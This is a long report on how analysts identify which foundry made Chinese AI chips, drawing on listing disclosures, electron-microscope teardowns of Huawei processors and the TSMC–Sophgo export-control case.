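Moore Threads could argue that its statement was true of the parts it wrote itself. A customer who wanted a chip that no foreign government could interfere with would still have wanted to know about the license. The license was an ordinary, legal purchase, but mentioning it would have weakened the company's marketing. A designer could have the same motive for not mentioning a legal order at TSMC.

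### State secrecy and the rules on disclosure

State secrecy is the hardest motive to document, because a company that relies on it usually can't explain why. It is most plausible for designers that supply the military or security agencies. Chinese rules on listed companies exempt state secrets from disclosure but forbid companies from using secrecy as advertising, for example by hinting that their chips are too important to discuss.

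The same rules protect trade secrets, which matter more for an ordinary AI chip designer. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) requires a company about to list to report what share of its purchases comes from its five largest suppliers. The company must name any supplier that provides more than half of its purchases or has newly entered the top five, and must also give names if it depends heavily on a few suppliers. It may apply for an exemption if a name is a state secret or a trade secret.

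Under 2023 CSRC guidance, trade secrets that normally qualify for exemption from disclosure include information about core technology. They also include business information about a customer or supplier if publishing it could seriously harm either party because of the international political and economic situation. The name of a foundry that fears US sanctions fits the second description almost exactly. The Shanghai Stock Exchange reviews the application for exemption and can insist on disclosure if it finds the reasons inadequate.

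Under CSRC rules that took effect in July 2025, a listed company decides for itself whether a disclosure exemption applies. It can replace a name with a code, give only a total, or leave out the key detail. It must disclose a withheld trade secret once the reason for secrecy has gone or the secret has leaked. It must also keep a record of each omission for at least ten years and send these records to the regulator and the exchange after each periodic report.

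Hong Kong requires less disclosure. A company applying to list there must state what percentage of its purchases comes from its largest supplier and from its five largest combined, and whether its directors or major shareholders have an interest in any of them. It need not name any supplier. A fabless company can therefore call its main foundries "Supplier A" and "Supplier B" and report how much it paid each. The investment banks that sponsor the listing have to check the main suppliers, so they normally know the names.

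US law has no rule requiring companies to name their foundries either. Companies must describe material risks and any sources of supply that matter to the business. Nvidia's annual reports name TSMC and Samsung as its wafer foundries and identify its memory suppliers. Nvidia risks little by doing so, and investors would be surprised if it stopped. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes another statement misleading. Investors could therefore have grounds to sue a company that called a chip domestic while concealing a foreign foundry, but probably not one that said nothing about the chip's origin.

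### What the listing documents give away

A coded disclosure can still reveal a lot, as MetaX's prospectus shows. It names a board assembler in Kunshan and several component sellers, but identifies the HBM and wafer suppliers only by letter. The table lists the companies among MetaX's five largest suppliers that provided wafers and some processing.

| Period | Wafer supplier | Purchases, million yuan | Share of all purchases |
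|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Company E | 7.6 | 41.9% |
| 2023 | Company D | 56.7 | 30.6% |
| 2023 | Company E | 36.5 | 19.7% |
| 2024 | Company D | 398.0 | 36.4% |
| January to March 2025 | Company C | 15.3 | 7.6% |

Company D was MetaX's largest supplier of any kind in 2024 but dropped out of the top five in early 2025. The fifth-largest supplier that quarter received 13.6 million yuan, so MetaX bought less than that from Company D, down at least 86% from an average of almost 100 million yuan a quarter in 2024. Company C appeared for the first time in the same quarter. MetaX would normally have had to name it as a new supplier, so it presumably relied on an exemption.

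A natural guess is that Company D is a foreign foundry that stopped accepting such orders around the end of 2024, and that Company C is a Chinese one. This fits MetaX's plans for a domestic supply chain. But MetaX also says it built up strategic stocks in 2024, which could have reduced its later orders, and a single quarter is a short period to judge from.

The HBM supplier, listed only as Company A, is easier to identify. It accounted for 46% of purchases in early 2025, when only three companies made HBM in large volume. Company A could still be a distributor that buys from one of them.

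In its prospectus summary, Biren describes its suppliers as mainly raw-material suppliers and contract manufacturers in China but names none of them, although the prospectus discloses the Entity List restrictions. Purchases from its largest supplier rose from 99 million yuan in 2023 to 308 million in the first half of 2025, when they made up 35% of all purchases. Biren evidently came to depend more on one company, but these figures don't show whether that company sells wafers, memory or something else.

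Cambricon named TSMC among its suppliers in the prospectus for its 2020 Shanghai listing. BIS put the company on the Entity List in December 2022, and identifications of its current foundry usually come from the press. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed people, that Cambricon would rely on SMIC's N+2 process for its 2026 production. The annual-report format for Shanghai companies includes the combined share of the five largest suppliers, and the trade-secret exemption can cover their names.

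More company filings are coming, though they may not name more foundries. Moore Threads' *《公司章程（草案）》修订对照表* (2026), a table of changes to its articles of association, prepares the company for a second listing in Hong Kong. MetaX's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), its half-year report, announces the same plan. Zhonghao Xinying has promised its investors that it will go public by the end of 2026 or buy back shares, so a filing may soon refer to the foundry that makes its Chana chip by a letter instead of a name.

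### Guessing the maker of Big Island

Outsiders can sometimes identify an unnamed foundry from other details a company discloses. In January 2021 Iluvatar CoreX (Tianshu Zhixin in Chinese) announced Big Island, a data-center processor it described as China's first 7 nm chip of its kind. AIwire's *China Unveils Its First 7nm Chip* noted that the company did not say where the chip was made.

AIwire found two clues that TSMC made Iluvatar's Big Island chip. Iluvatar's website listed TSMC as a partner, and the company said it had packaged the chip's 24 billion transistors with 2.5D chip-on-wafer-on-substrate technology, which is TSMC's CoWoS. Neither clue is conclusive alone, since a partner list may refer to another product and companies sometimes use "CoWoS" loosely. Together with the chip's 7 nm node, they make a strong case. At the time, TSMC made most of the world's 7 nm chips, Samsung was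 the only other foundry selling such a process widely, and observers did not yet know that SMIC could make 7 nm chips.

Iluvatar had little to hide when it left out the name of its foundry. It reported a speed of 147 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,352. A Chinese company could legally order such a chip from TSMC in 2021, because the United States had no rule on the performance of AI chips sold to China until October 2022. Iluvatar may have done so because "China's first 7 nm chip" sounded more impressive without the foundry's name.

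### Is silence evidence of a violation?

It is weak evidence, because companies with nothing to hide are often silent too. A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how weak. Suppose that 20% of the chips in some group were made in breach of US export controls. Suppose also that designers keep quiet about the foundry in 95% of those cases, and in 80% of the legal ones. The probability that a chip with an unnamed foundry involves a violation is then:

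(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 23%

Out of 100 chips, 83 would have designers who don't name the foundry, and 19 of those 83 designers would be violators. A designer's silence therefore raises the estimated probability of a violation from 20% to 23%, which is hardly enough to justify an investigation.

In the same example, an outsider learns more when a designer names its foundry than when it stays silent. Of the 100 designers, 17 would name one, and one of those 17 would be a violator, so the probability that a designer is a violator falls from 20% to about 6% if it names a foundry. This assumes that the names are true, and a violator has an obvious reason to lie.

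The result depends mostly on how often law-abiding designers decline to name their foundry. If they did so in only 10% of cases, the probability that a silent designer is in breach would rise to 70%. Nobody has measured the rate. It is probably high for Chinese AI chips, because designers have many motives for silence unrelated to a breach, and Big Island shows that the practice predates the chip rules.

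Buyers can't assume the worst of a designer that doesn't name its foundry, because the designer can lose its supply by disclosing the name, and outsiders can't easily check the name they are given. Silence can reveal a lot when sellers can prove their claims at no cost, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers published in 1981. In that case, the seller with the best goods discloses their quality, which gives the second best a reason to do the same, and eventually buyers assume the worst of anyone who is still silent.

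Other facts about a chip are usually more informative than the missing name. If a Chinese designer sold a real 3 nm processor in volume, it would face serious questions about who made the chip whether or not it named a foundry, since SMIC could not have made it. A designer that stops naming its foundry, as Cambricon did, also deserves attention, but the obvious explanation in that case is that the company had become a target of sanctions and had more to lose.

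### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The best argument for a legal duty to name the foundry follows from the same arithmetic. If every honest company had to name its foundry, those that refused would stand out. Regulators could also punish a false name as securities fraud, which they can't do when a company gives no name.

Investors have their own reasons to want the foundry named. Iluvatar says its chip designs will overtake Nvidia's Blackwell in 2026 and the newer Rubin in 2027, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU-Maker Challenges Nvidia in Three-Year Development Plan* (2026). If Iluvatar has to rely on a Chinese foundry, it must beat Rubin, a 3 nm chip, with much less dense silicon, so shareholders can't judge the promise without knowing who makes its chips. MetaX had prepaid 1.1 billion yuan by March 2025, largely for wafers and HBM, and warns that it could lose money if the goods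 never arrive, but its investors can't look up who holds the money.

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is a precedent for forcing companies to trace their suppliers. It requires listed manufacturers to investigate whether certain metals in their products come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors. Many, including Nvidia, publish lists of the smelters that processed the metals. Complying has been expensive, and a US court struck down part of the rule as compelled speech. Companies still collected names from several levels down their supply chains, while a chip designer has to look only one level down to find its foundry.

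However, there are serious objections to a disclosure rule. China has no reason to impose one, since its regulator already accepts exposure to foreign political pressure as grounds for secrecy, and the United States can't impose one on a company that neither lists nor sells there. For a Chinese designer, disclosure would also give BIS a list of targets. Companies would probably respond by staying private or ordering through intermediaries, and the public would learn less than it does from MetaX's coded table.

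A designer that is breaking the law could falsely name a foundry that is allowed to make its chips. A duty to disclose the foundry would therefore bind mainly honest companies unless someone checked the answers against the foundry's order records or the chip itself. Even a true answer would not show which of the foundry's plants made the chip.

A confidential register, open to regulators but not to competitors, would address the commercial objections. It would not help much with export controls, because BIS would have no access to a register in Beijing and Chinese designers would have no reason to join one in Washington.

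## What examining a chip can show

A teardown lets a laboratory check a chip's manufacturer without the designer's help, because every manufacturing process leaves structures in the silicon that an electron microscope can measure. TechInsights, a firm in Ottawa, has dominated the teardown business for decades. It buys electronic products, takes them apart and sells the results to subscribers. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has built a competing laboratory in Oregon and published its first public teardown in June 2026.

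### From a phone to a process name

The SemiAnalysis teardown examined the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes the teardown in enough detail to follow most of the steps.

The laboratory first buys a sample, ideally a phone from a shop, because the analysts then know they have the chip that ordinary customers receive. A chip from a broker could be a prototype or a relabeled part.

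Package markings usually include a part number and a date code. The date code gives the packaging date, so the dies inside must have been made by then. Before the package is cut open, an X-ray scan can show how many dies it holds. Some Mate 80 phones use memory from CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. SemiAnalysis estimated the size of those memory dies from an X-ray scan alone, and the result matched a known CXMT process.

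Technicians remove the package, typically with acid or by grinding, and photograph the bare die under an optical microscope. They often strip away the wiring first, because it hides the transistors. The photograph shows the die's area, the designer's part number and the floorplan, which is the arrangement of processor cores, memory and other blocks. It may also show alignment marks or edge structures in a particular foundry's style. Unlike a part number, a floorplan is hard to change, so a new one is good evidence of a new design. It is weaker evidence of a new foundry, since one foundry can make both designs.

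The decisive measurements require a cross-section. A focused ion beam cuts a slice of the die, usually less than 100 nm thick, and a transmission electron microscope images it by passing electrons through it. SemiAnalysis cut in two directions. A cut across the transistors' fins shows the spacing of the fins and the height of the standard circuits. A cut across the gates shows the gate pitch. Each direction also shows about half of the wiring layers clearly.

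Some of these images cover a strip 321 nm wide on a die nearly 12 mm across, so a cut can easily miss its target. SemiAnalysis aimed one cut at the logic in the graphics processor and got rows of three and five fins, which did not fit a logic circuit. The laboratory then identified the chemical elements in the slice from the X-rays they gave off under the electron beam, and found that the cut had landed in a neighboring block of SRAM.

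That mistake produced a measurement of the memory cell. It was 406 nm tall, and its reported area implies a width of 114 nm, or two gate pitches:

406 nm × 114 nm = 46,284 nm², or about 0.046 µm²

This cell had eight transistors. SemiAnalysis estimated that the more common six-transistor cell, which it did not measure directly, would be 228 nm tall and have an area of 0.026 µm², about the same as in Samsung's 7 nm process.

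The last step is to compare the results with those from chips whose maker is known. SemiAnalysis used the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6, an improved version of its N7 process. The table gives Ahmad and Wagner's figures. Those for SMIC's older N+2 process are calculated from the percentage changes they report. M0 is the lowest wiring layer, M1 is the next one up, and so on.

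| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030) | TSMC N6 (Helio G99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard circuit | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | About 40 nm |
| Peak density, million transistors per mm² | Roughly 90 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Gate pitch alone cannot distinguish SMIC's N+3 from TSMC's N6, because both measure 57 nm, but their M1 pitches clearly differ. A laboratory therefore needs several dimensions that together match one known process. Comparing a single dimension can also be very misleading. N+3's M0 pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's 2 nm-class Panther Lake, but Intel's process is much denser overall. Ahmad and Wagner put the M0 comparison in their headline and then called it cherry-picked for that reason.

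The reference chip also indicates the size of the measurement error. SemiAnalysis measured a fin pitch of 34 nm on the Helio G99, compared with 33 nm in published figures for N7. One M2 reading was 43 nm instead of about 40 nm, probably because the wires in that spot were sparse. Errors of this size could easily hide the difference between the M2 pitches of N+2 and N+3, but would not hide the difference between their gate pitches. Ahmad and Wagner warn that their figures come from "a handful of cuts".

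Copying could make it harder to match a chip to a manufacturing process. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, N+2 is reputed to be a close copy of TSMC's N7. But N+2's gate pitch is 6 nm wider than N7's, so a laboratory could still tell them apart by measuring it.

Subscribers can pay TechInsights for more detailed analysis. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* reports electrical tests on individual transistors from the die, and *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the whole set of masks, layer by layer. These reports help competitors understand how a process works, but analysts have usually identified the process well before then.

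### Four Huawei processors

Huawei's Kirin 9000S chip appeared in the Mate 60 Pro phone in late August 2023. TSMC had made Huawei's best phone chips until US sanctions stopped it in late 2020, after which Huawei's flagship phones used Qualcomm processors limited to 4G. The new Huawei-designed chip was a surprise, and it could have come from either leftover TSMC stock or a Chinese foundry.

TechInsights gave its first answer within 24 hours of starting work. The die measured 107 mm², 2% more than the 105 mm² of the older Kirin 9000, which TSMC made, so its size alone was consistent with old stock. Other features pointed to SMIC. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process* notes that the die's markings differed from the Kirin 9000's and that its floorplan included Huawei's own processor and graphics cores. The first measurements showed structures finer than SMIC's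 14 nm process and coarser than 5 nm. The gate, fin and lower wiring pitches then showed that the process was 7 nm.

SemiAnalysis had reported a year earlier that SMIC was shipping chips made on its first 7 nm process, N+1. The Mate 60 Pro showed that SMIC could supply a mass-market phone. A Bloomberg story reprinted by Air Freight News described celebration in the Chinese technology industry and debate in the United States over whether the sanctions worked.

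When Huawei launched the Qingyun L540 laptop with a 5 nm processor, the Kirin 9006C, some industry experts speculated that SMIC could already make 5 nm chips. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* concluded with high confidence that TSMC had made the processor. The package resembled the Kirin 9000's and carried a date code for week 35 of 2020 (late August), about two weeks before the US cutoff. The die had the same wiring layers as the Kirin 9000 and was made with the same process.

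Examining a chip can also show that it is less advanced than expected. Many in the industry expected Huawei's MateBook Fold laptop, launched in May 2025, to contain a 5 nm-class chip made on SMIC's N+3 process. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that the chip was made on N+2, the same process as in the 2023 phone. Huawei had never said that the laptop used a more advanced node. Similarly, the Mate 70 phones were rumored to use a 6 nm chip called the Kirin 9100, but TechInsights found a 7 nm chip called the Kirin 9020, according to PhoneArena's *Mystery solved as report tells us which chip powers Huawei's Mate 70*.

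From the X90, TechInsights inferred that SMIC probably could not yet make a 5 nm equivalent at scale. Less than six months later, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) reported that the Kirin 9030 was made on N+3. Observers had guessed that its process was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved N+2. The earlier inference largely held, because N+3 is much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. But a chip's process is only a lower limit on what its foundry can do. Huawei may have had reasons to use an older process for the X90, a laptop chip, while SMIC prepared a newer one for phones.

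TechInsights released its detailed measurements of the Kirin 9030 only to subscribers. SemiAnalysis made its own measurements public six months later, and they support the same conclusion. Agreement between two rival laboratories with separate samples is stronger evidence than either report alone. The name "N+3" is partly a convention, since SMIC had published no roadmap mentioning it. The laboratories established that the Kirin 9030 was made on a process denser than N+2, with the dimensions in the table.

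### Why AI accelerators are harder

Ascend accelerators are harder to obtain for examination than phone chips because Huawei sells them mostly inside servers, to large Chinese customers who have little reason to pass one to a foreign laboratory. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had obtained an Ascend 910C and finished its initial analyses, which it released to early-access subscribers. The public learned only in October, from Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), that TSMC had made the chip's logic dies.

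People who asked for anonymity because the report was private disclosed TechInsights' earlier finding that TSMC had made an Ascend 910B, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Outsiders then had no images or measurements to check, so they had to rely on TechInsights' reputation and on Bloomberg's account of a document it could not publish.

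No laboratory appears to have published a teardown of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main accelerator in 2026. Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei did not name the foundry when it announced the chip. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* states that SMIC makes the first version, the 950PR, on its N+3 process, but cites no physical examination.

In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* used the Kirin 9030 to argue that N+3 would not be viable for data-center chips, because large dies on a new and difficult process would have low yields. The illustrative defect rate that gave a 45% yield for the Ascend 950's logic dies would give a 76% yield for dies the size of the Kirin 9030 (about 140 mm²).

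Both positions may be right. Huawei may accept a yield that would ruin an ordinary supplier, because its Chinese customers cannot freely buy the alternatives, and TechInsights itself thought China might persist for reasons of national pride. The phone chip shows that SMIC can run the process but not whether SMIC uses it for the accelerator, which a laboratory examination of one Ascend 950 would establish.

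### Questions a die cannot answer

Matching a chip to a process used to be nearly the same as matching it to a company, but this is becoming less true in China. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC, the Shanghai foundry also known as Huali, and its parent Hua Hong, at the government's direction. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei is also building its own factories and works with SMIC on manufacturing methods. If several companies run nearly the same process, a cross-section will identify the process but not the factory. Small differences between production lines might distinguish them, but a laboratory would first need samples known to come from each.

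A teardown also cannot easily show which machines a factory used. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the older kind available to SMIC, prints lines about 80 nm apart in a single exposure. To make finer lines, a factory prints a coarse pattern, coats the sides of each line and removes the original, which leaves two lines in place of one. Doing this twice leaves four. SemiAnalysis found the Kirin's fins on a 32 nm grid, a quarter of 128 nm, and M0 wires that alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which is consistent with quadrupling.

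Ahmad and Wagner would not say from their images which layers of either chip a factory had printed with the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The images distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but they do not show the wavelength of the light or where the machine was made. A claim that a chip was made without foreign equipment therefore has to be checked at the factory.

A die doesn't identify the customer either. Examining the dies inside Huawei's accelerators showed that TSMC had made them, but only TSMC's order records could show who had ordered them. The date of manufacture is also uncertain, since a company can store dies for years before packaging them. After the 910C findings, TSMC responded that the die appeared to be the one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not newer production, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*.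 An old design in a new package is consistent with Huawei using up a stockpile, but also with someone continuing to make the old design.

### One sample and a mixed supply

Opening one chip can prove that some units of a product contain foreign dies, but not that every unit contains only domestic ones. Patel and colleagues describe an Ascend line that mixed dies from TSMC and SMIC, so a buyer who opened a single chip could have concluded that the product was either foreign or domestic.

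Suppose that 10% of the units of some chip came from a second foundry. Each random sample then has a 90% chance of missing it, and the chance that n samples all miss is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times:

- 1 sample: 90%
- 28 samples: 0.9²⁸ ≈ 5.2%
- 29 samples: 0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

If a second foundry made 10% of the chips, a laboratory would need to examine 29 random samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one chip from that foundry. It would need five samples if the second foundry made half of the chips, and 299 if it made 1%.

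Buying 29 accelerators would cost about $580,000 at the price of around $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 950DT, the more powerful version. The laboratory work would probably cost less than 29 full teardowns, because a layout normally fits only one foundry's process. Once analysts had fully examined one die of each layout, a photograph of the floorplan should be enough to sort the rest by foundry.

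Getting random samples is the harder problem. If a laboratory buys four servers with eight accelerators each, and all the chips in a server come from the same foundry, it has 32 chips but in effect only four samples. Its chance of missing a foundry that made 10% of the chips is 0.9⁴, or 66%. A company that wanted to hide a foreign source could also steer that source's chips to customers who would never sell one.

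Mate 80 phones contain memory from more than one supplier. SemiAnalysis opened more than one phone with 16 GB of memory and found Samsung memory in some and CXMT memory in others. A laboratory with only one phone would have correctly reported one supplier, and a headline might then have called the Mate 80's memory Korean or Chinese.

### Clues that fall short of a teardown

Photographs of a die are the most useful substitute for examining a chip directly, because enthusiasts publish them for free. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reported on photographs by an enthusiast known as Kurnalsalts of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, and the later 910B. The two dies differed a great deal, and the 910B had fewer cores. The headline called the 910B "SMIC-produced", but the text said only that SMIC had allegedly made it. TechInsights later found a TSMC-made 910B. The photographed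 die may well have been SMIC's, but readers who took the headline to apply to every 910B were misled.

The same enthusiast opened a Kunpeng 930, a Huawei server processor, in 2025. TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) relayed an interpretation that TSMC had made the computing dies at 5 nm and SMIC the input-output die, perhaps at 14 nm, but its headline left open which of the two foundries was behind the chip. Patel and colleagues also believed that Huawei had obtained the processor from TSMC. Measuring the gate pitch would probably show which foundry made the computing dies, because the pitch is about 51 nm in TSMC's 5 nm process and 57 nm in SMIC's N+3.

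Performance per watt is a poor guide to a chip's process node, even though a denser process normally saves power. Every core in the Kirin 9030 gained the same process improvement over its predecessor, the Kirin 9020, which used N+2. Yet on integer calculations, the smallest cores did 45% more work per watt than before, while the middle cores did 7% less. A reviewer who tested only the middle cores might have concluded that SMIC had made no progress.

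Comparing chips from different companies is a worse way to judge a manufacturing process. Ahmad and Wagner note that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 W instead of 4.5 W, which makes it about 5.4 times as efficient. That gap comes partly from TSMC's better process and partly from Apple's better design, and a benchmark alone can't show how much each contributes.

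A chip's package sometimes helps identify when the chip was made or who made it. The Kirin 9006C's package suggested a date of 2020, which the die confirmed, and the package of Iluvatar's Big Island pointed to TSMC. But an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) may have assembled the package, in which case it reveals little about who made the logic die.

Examining a chip can reveal something about its memory. Huawei said that the Ascend 950PR used in-house HBM. Epoch AI looked at a purported photograph of the chip and judged that the memory sat too far from the computing dies to be HBM. The placement and the modest bandwidth suggested something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones. The inference is reasonable, but the photograph may not be genuine, and Huawei may be using the term "HBM" loosely.

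Job advertisements are weaker evidence still. A designer that advertises for layout engineers with experience of a particular foundry's process is probably considering that foundry, but it may be hiring for a future chip or want the engineers' general skills. An investigator can use the advertisement to decide which foundry to ask about, but it doesn't show that anyone placed an order.

Customs records sort chips into broad categories and seldom give a process or a foundry. Analysts use trade and supply figures mainly to estimate how many chips a country could make, and a designer can invalidate the assumptions behind those estimates. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues argued that Huawei would run short of foreign HBM. They estimated that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, and concluded that Huawei's output would fall if no one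 smuggled in more.

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million Ascends for 2026. It thinks Chinese HBM will support about 240,000 of those chips, so the forecast of domestic memory was not the main error. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, which don't need conventional HBM, and most of the remainder use HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025.

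## What a foundry can know about its customer

A foundry knows the name on every order, unlike a laboratory examining an opened chip, but it has to work out what the chip is for and who will end up with it. How much effort it must make is a legal question, because US export rules hold companies responsible for what they had reason to know as well as what they actually knew.

### "Knowledge" and red flags

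Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company has "knowledge" of a fact if it is certain of the fact or aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it already has or deliberately avoids learning more. Deciding not to ask therefore does not protect a sales manager who suspects that a customer is buying for Huawei.

What a foundry must know to violate export controls depends on the rule. The foreign direct product rule for Huawei requires knowledge of Huawei's involvement, but for AI chips above the performance limit, the foundry only has to know where the chip is going. If a Taiwanese foundry ships such a chip without a license to a customer it knows to be in China, BIS can seek a civil fine even if the foundry believed the chip was under the limit. An honest mistake could reduce the fine and would normally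 rule out criminal charges, which require a willful violation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also publishes a list of "red flags", circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. Typical examples are a customer who won't explain what a product is for and a freight company named as the final destination. A seller that notices a red flag has to ask about the end use, end user and destination until it has a satisfactory explanation. If it can't get one, BIS expects it to request an advisory opinion or apply for a license.

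In October 2023, BIS added red flags for foundries. Red Flag 19 applies to a chip that has more than 50 billion transistors and uses HBM, whatever the customer says about its performance. Nvidia's A100, with 54.2 billion transistors and HBM, would trigger it. In January 2025, BIS acknowledged that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors can also exceed the performance limit, and that the flag gave foundries no guidance on such orders.

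### The Sophgo order

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. In 2023 and 2024, it made a large AI die for Sophgo, a Chinese designer of AI and server processors with ties to the cryptocurrency mining machine maker Bitmain. TechInsights then opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a TSMC die. Two people familiar with the US investigation told Reuters that this die matched the one TSMC had made for Sophgo (republished in Claims Journal, 2025).

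TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In October 2024, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted entity or gone into its products. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. TMTPost, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that Sophgo had also given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it had no connection with the case.

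The physical examination is good evidence that Huawei had TSMC dies. The evidence that Sophgo ordered them is less direct because it comes from anonymous sources, though TSMC's decision to stop supplying Sophgo supports their account. No public document shows what Sophgo and Huawei agreed, or whether other companies acted as intermediaries.

In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or more advanced to China if they could be used for AI. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that certain shipments now need a license. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security can send one without writing a new rule, and the recipient can't later claim it didn't know about the requirement. The order covered a type of chip rather than a particular buyer, so it also affected designers with no connection to Huawei. Macao News, citing the South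 China Morning Post, reported that mainland designers feared TSMC would extend the halt to central processors, self-driving chips and high-end phone chips.

BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, among the 16 entities it added that month.

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the US research organization RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei. *Moolenaar* (2026), a House Select Committee on China press release about a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, puts the figure at "millions" of logic dies, delivered in 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website refers to "potentially millions". These figures do not independently confirm one another, because no one has published TSMC's order records and the House letter relies on SemiAnalysis.

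The estimate is roughly consistent with the possible fine. Reuters's sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and that the legal maximum is twice the value of the transactions. This implies sales of at least $500 million, which buys 50,000 wafers at an illustrative $10,000 each. About 80 dies the size of those in the Ascend 910C (665 mm²) fit on a wafer, so TSMC would have made about four million dies. To match the estimate, three million of them would have had to be usable. That is a high yield for such a large die, but AI chip designers often switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip.

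### No announced penalty

As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor TSMC had announced a charge, a settlement or a fine. BIS usually begins with a proposed charging letter, which lists the dates and value of the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. TSMC's annual report for 2025 lists a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding and says that the company is still cooperating with the authorities' requests for information.

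Some officials have described the matter as if it were closed. In *Moolenaar* (2025), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" but named no penalty. He added that China would now have to rely on its own production, which suggests he was praising the supply cutoff. Federal law generally allows five years to seek civil penalties, so BIS could act on the earliest 2023 shipments until 2028.

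Three other settlements indicate how large a fine might be. They involved the disk drive maker Seagate, the chip factory equipment maker Applied Materials, and the German engineering company Bosch. The Seagate figures come from the same Reuters story. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* describes the second case, and *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty* (Morales, 2026) reports the third. The last column applies each ratio to an assumed $500 million of TSMC sales.

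| Company and date | Buyer | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as share of sales | Same share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Huawei | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% | About $136 million |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | SMIC | About $126 million | About $252 million | 200% | $1 billion |
| Bosch, June 2026 | Huawei | $72 million | $36 million | 50% | $250 million |

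Applied Materials paid the maximum legal fine, and its conduct differed from anything publicly alleged against TSMC. BIS had sent the company an is-informed letter in September 2020 about its sales to SMIC. Applied Materials then moved final assembly and testing of the equipment to South Korea, on the theory that this made the machines foreign products outside US control. BIS found that the company did this only to avoid the license requirement. Because Applied Materials knew both the buyer and the rule, a fine at the same rate for TSMC would be hard to justify without evidence that TSMC knew both too.

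Trade politics may have slowed the TSMC investigation, though nobody has shown that they affected it. In March 2025, TSMC promised to invest a further $100 billion in the United States, and weeks later the US and Taiwanese governments began renegotiating their trade relationship.

### The argument that a foundry cannot check

The main defense of TSMC is that no foundry could have verified what Sophgo told it. The argument has four premises:

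1. US controls depend on a chip's performance, which a foundry can't read reliably from a design file.
2. Its contract may forbid it to analyze the file.
3. Another company may package the dies, so the foundry may never see the finished chip.
4. The foundry doesn't see who buys or uses the finished product.

If all four hold, the foundry has to take the customer's word, and a dishonest customer can get a controlled chip made.

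BIS gave the first three in January 2025, when it explained why foundries needed a simpler test. TSMC gave the fourth in its annual report for 2024, where it wrote that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses products that contain its chips. The Taipei Times (2025) reported the passage as a list of difficulties TSMC faces in ensuring that its customers comply with export controls.

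A year later, TSMC strengthened the passage. The 2025 report adds that export controls often depend on characteristics "that foundries may not be able to verify independently". It also names TSMC's customers as possible sources of diversion, whereas the earlier version mentioned business partners and third parties.

TSMC and BIS both had reasons to stress how hard violations are to detect. A company under investigation benefits from describing the violation as undetectable, and risk disclosures protect it from investors who might later say it gave no warning. BIS was justifying a broad new license requirement. However, TSMC's lawyers could use the agency's reasons for the 2025 rule in a case about chips made in 2023 and 2024.

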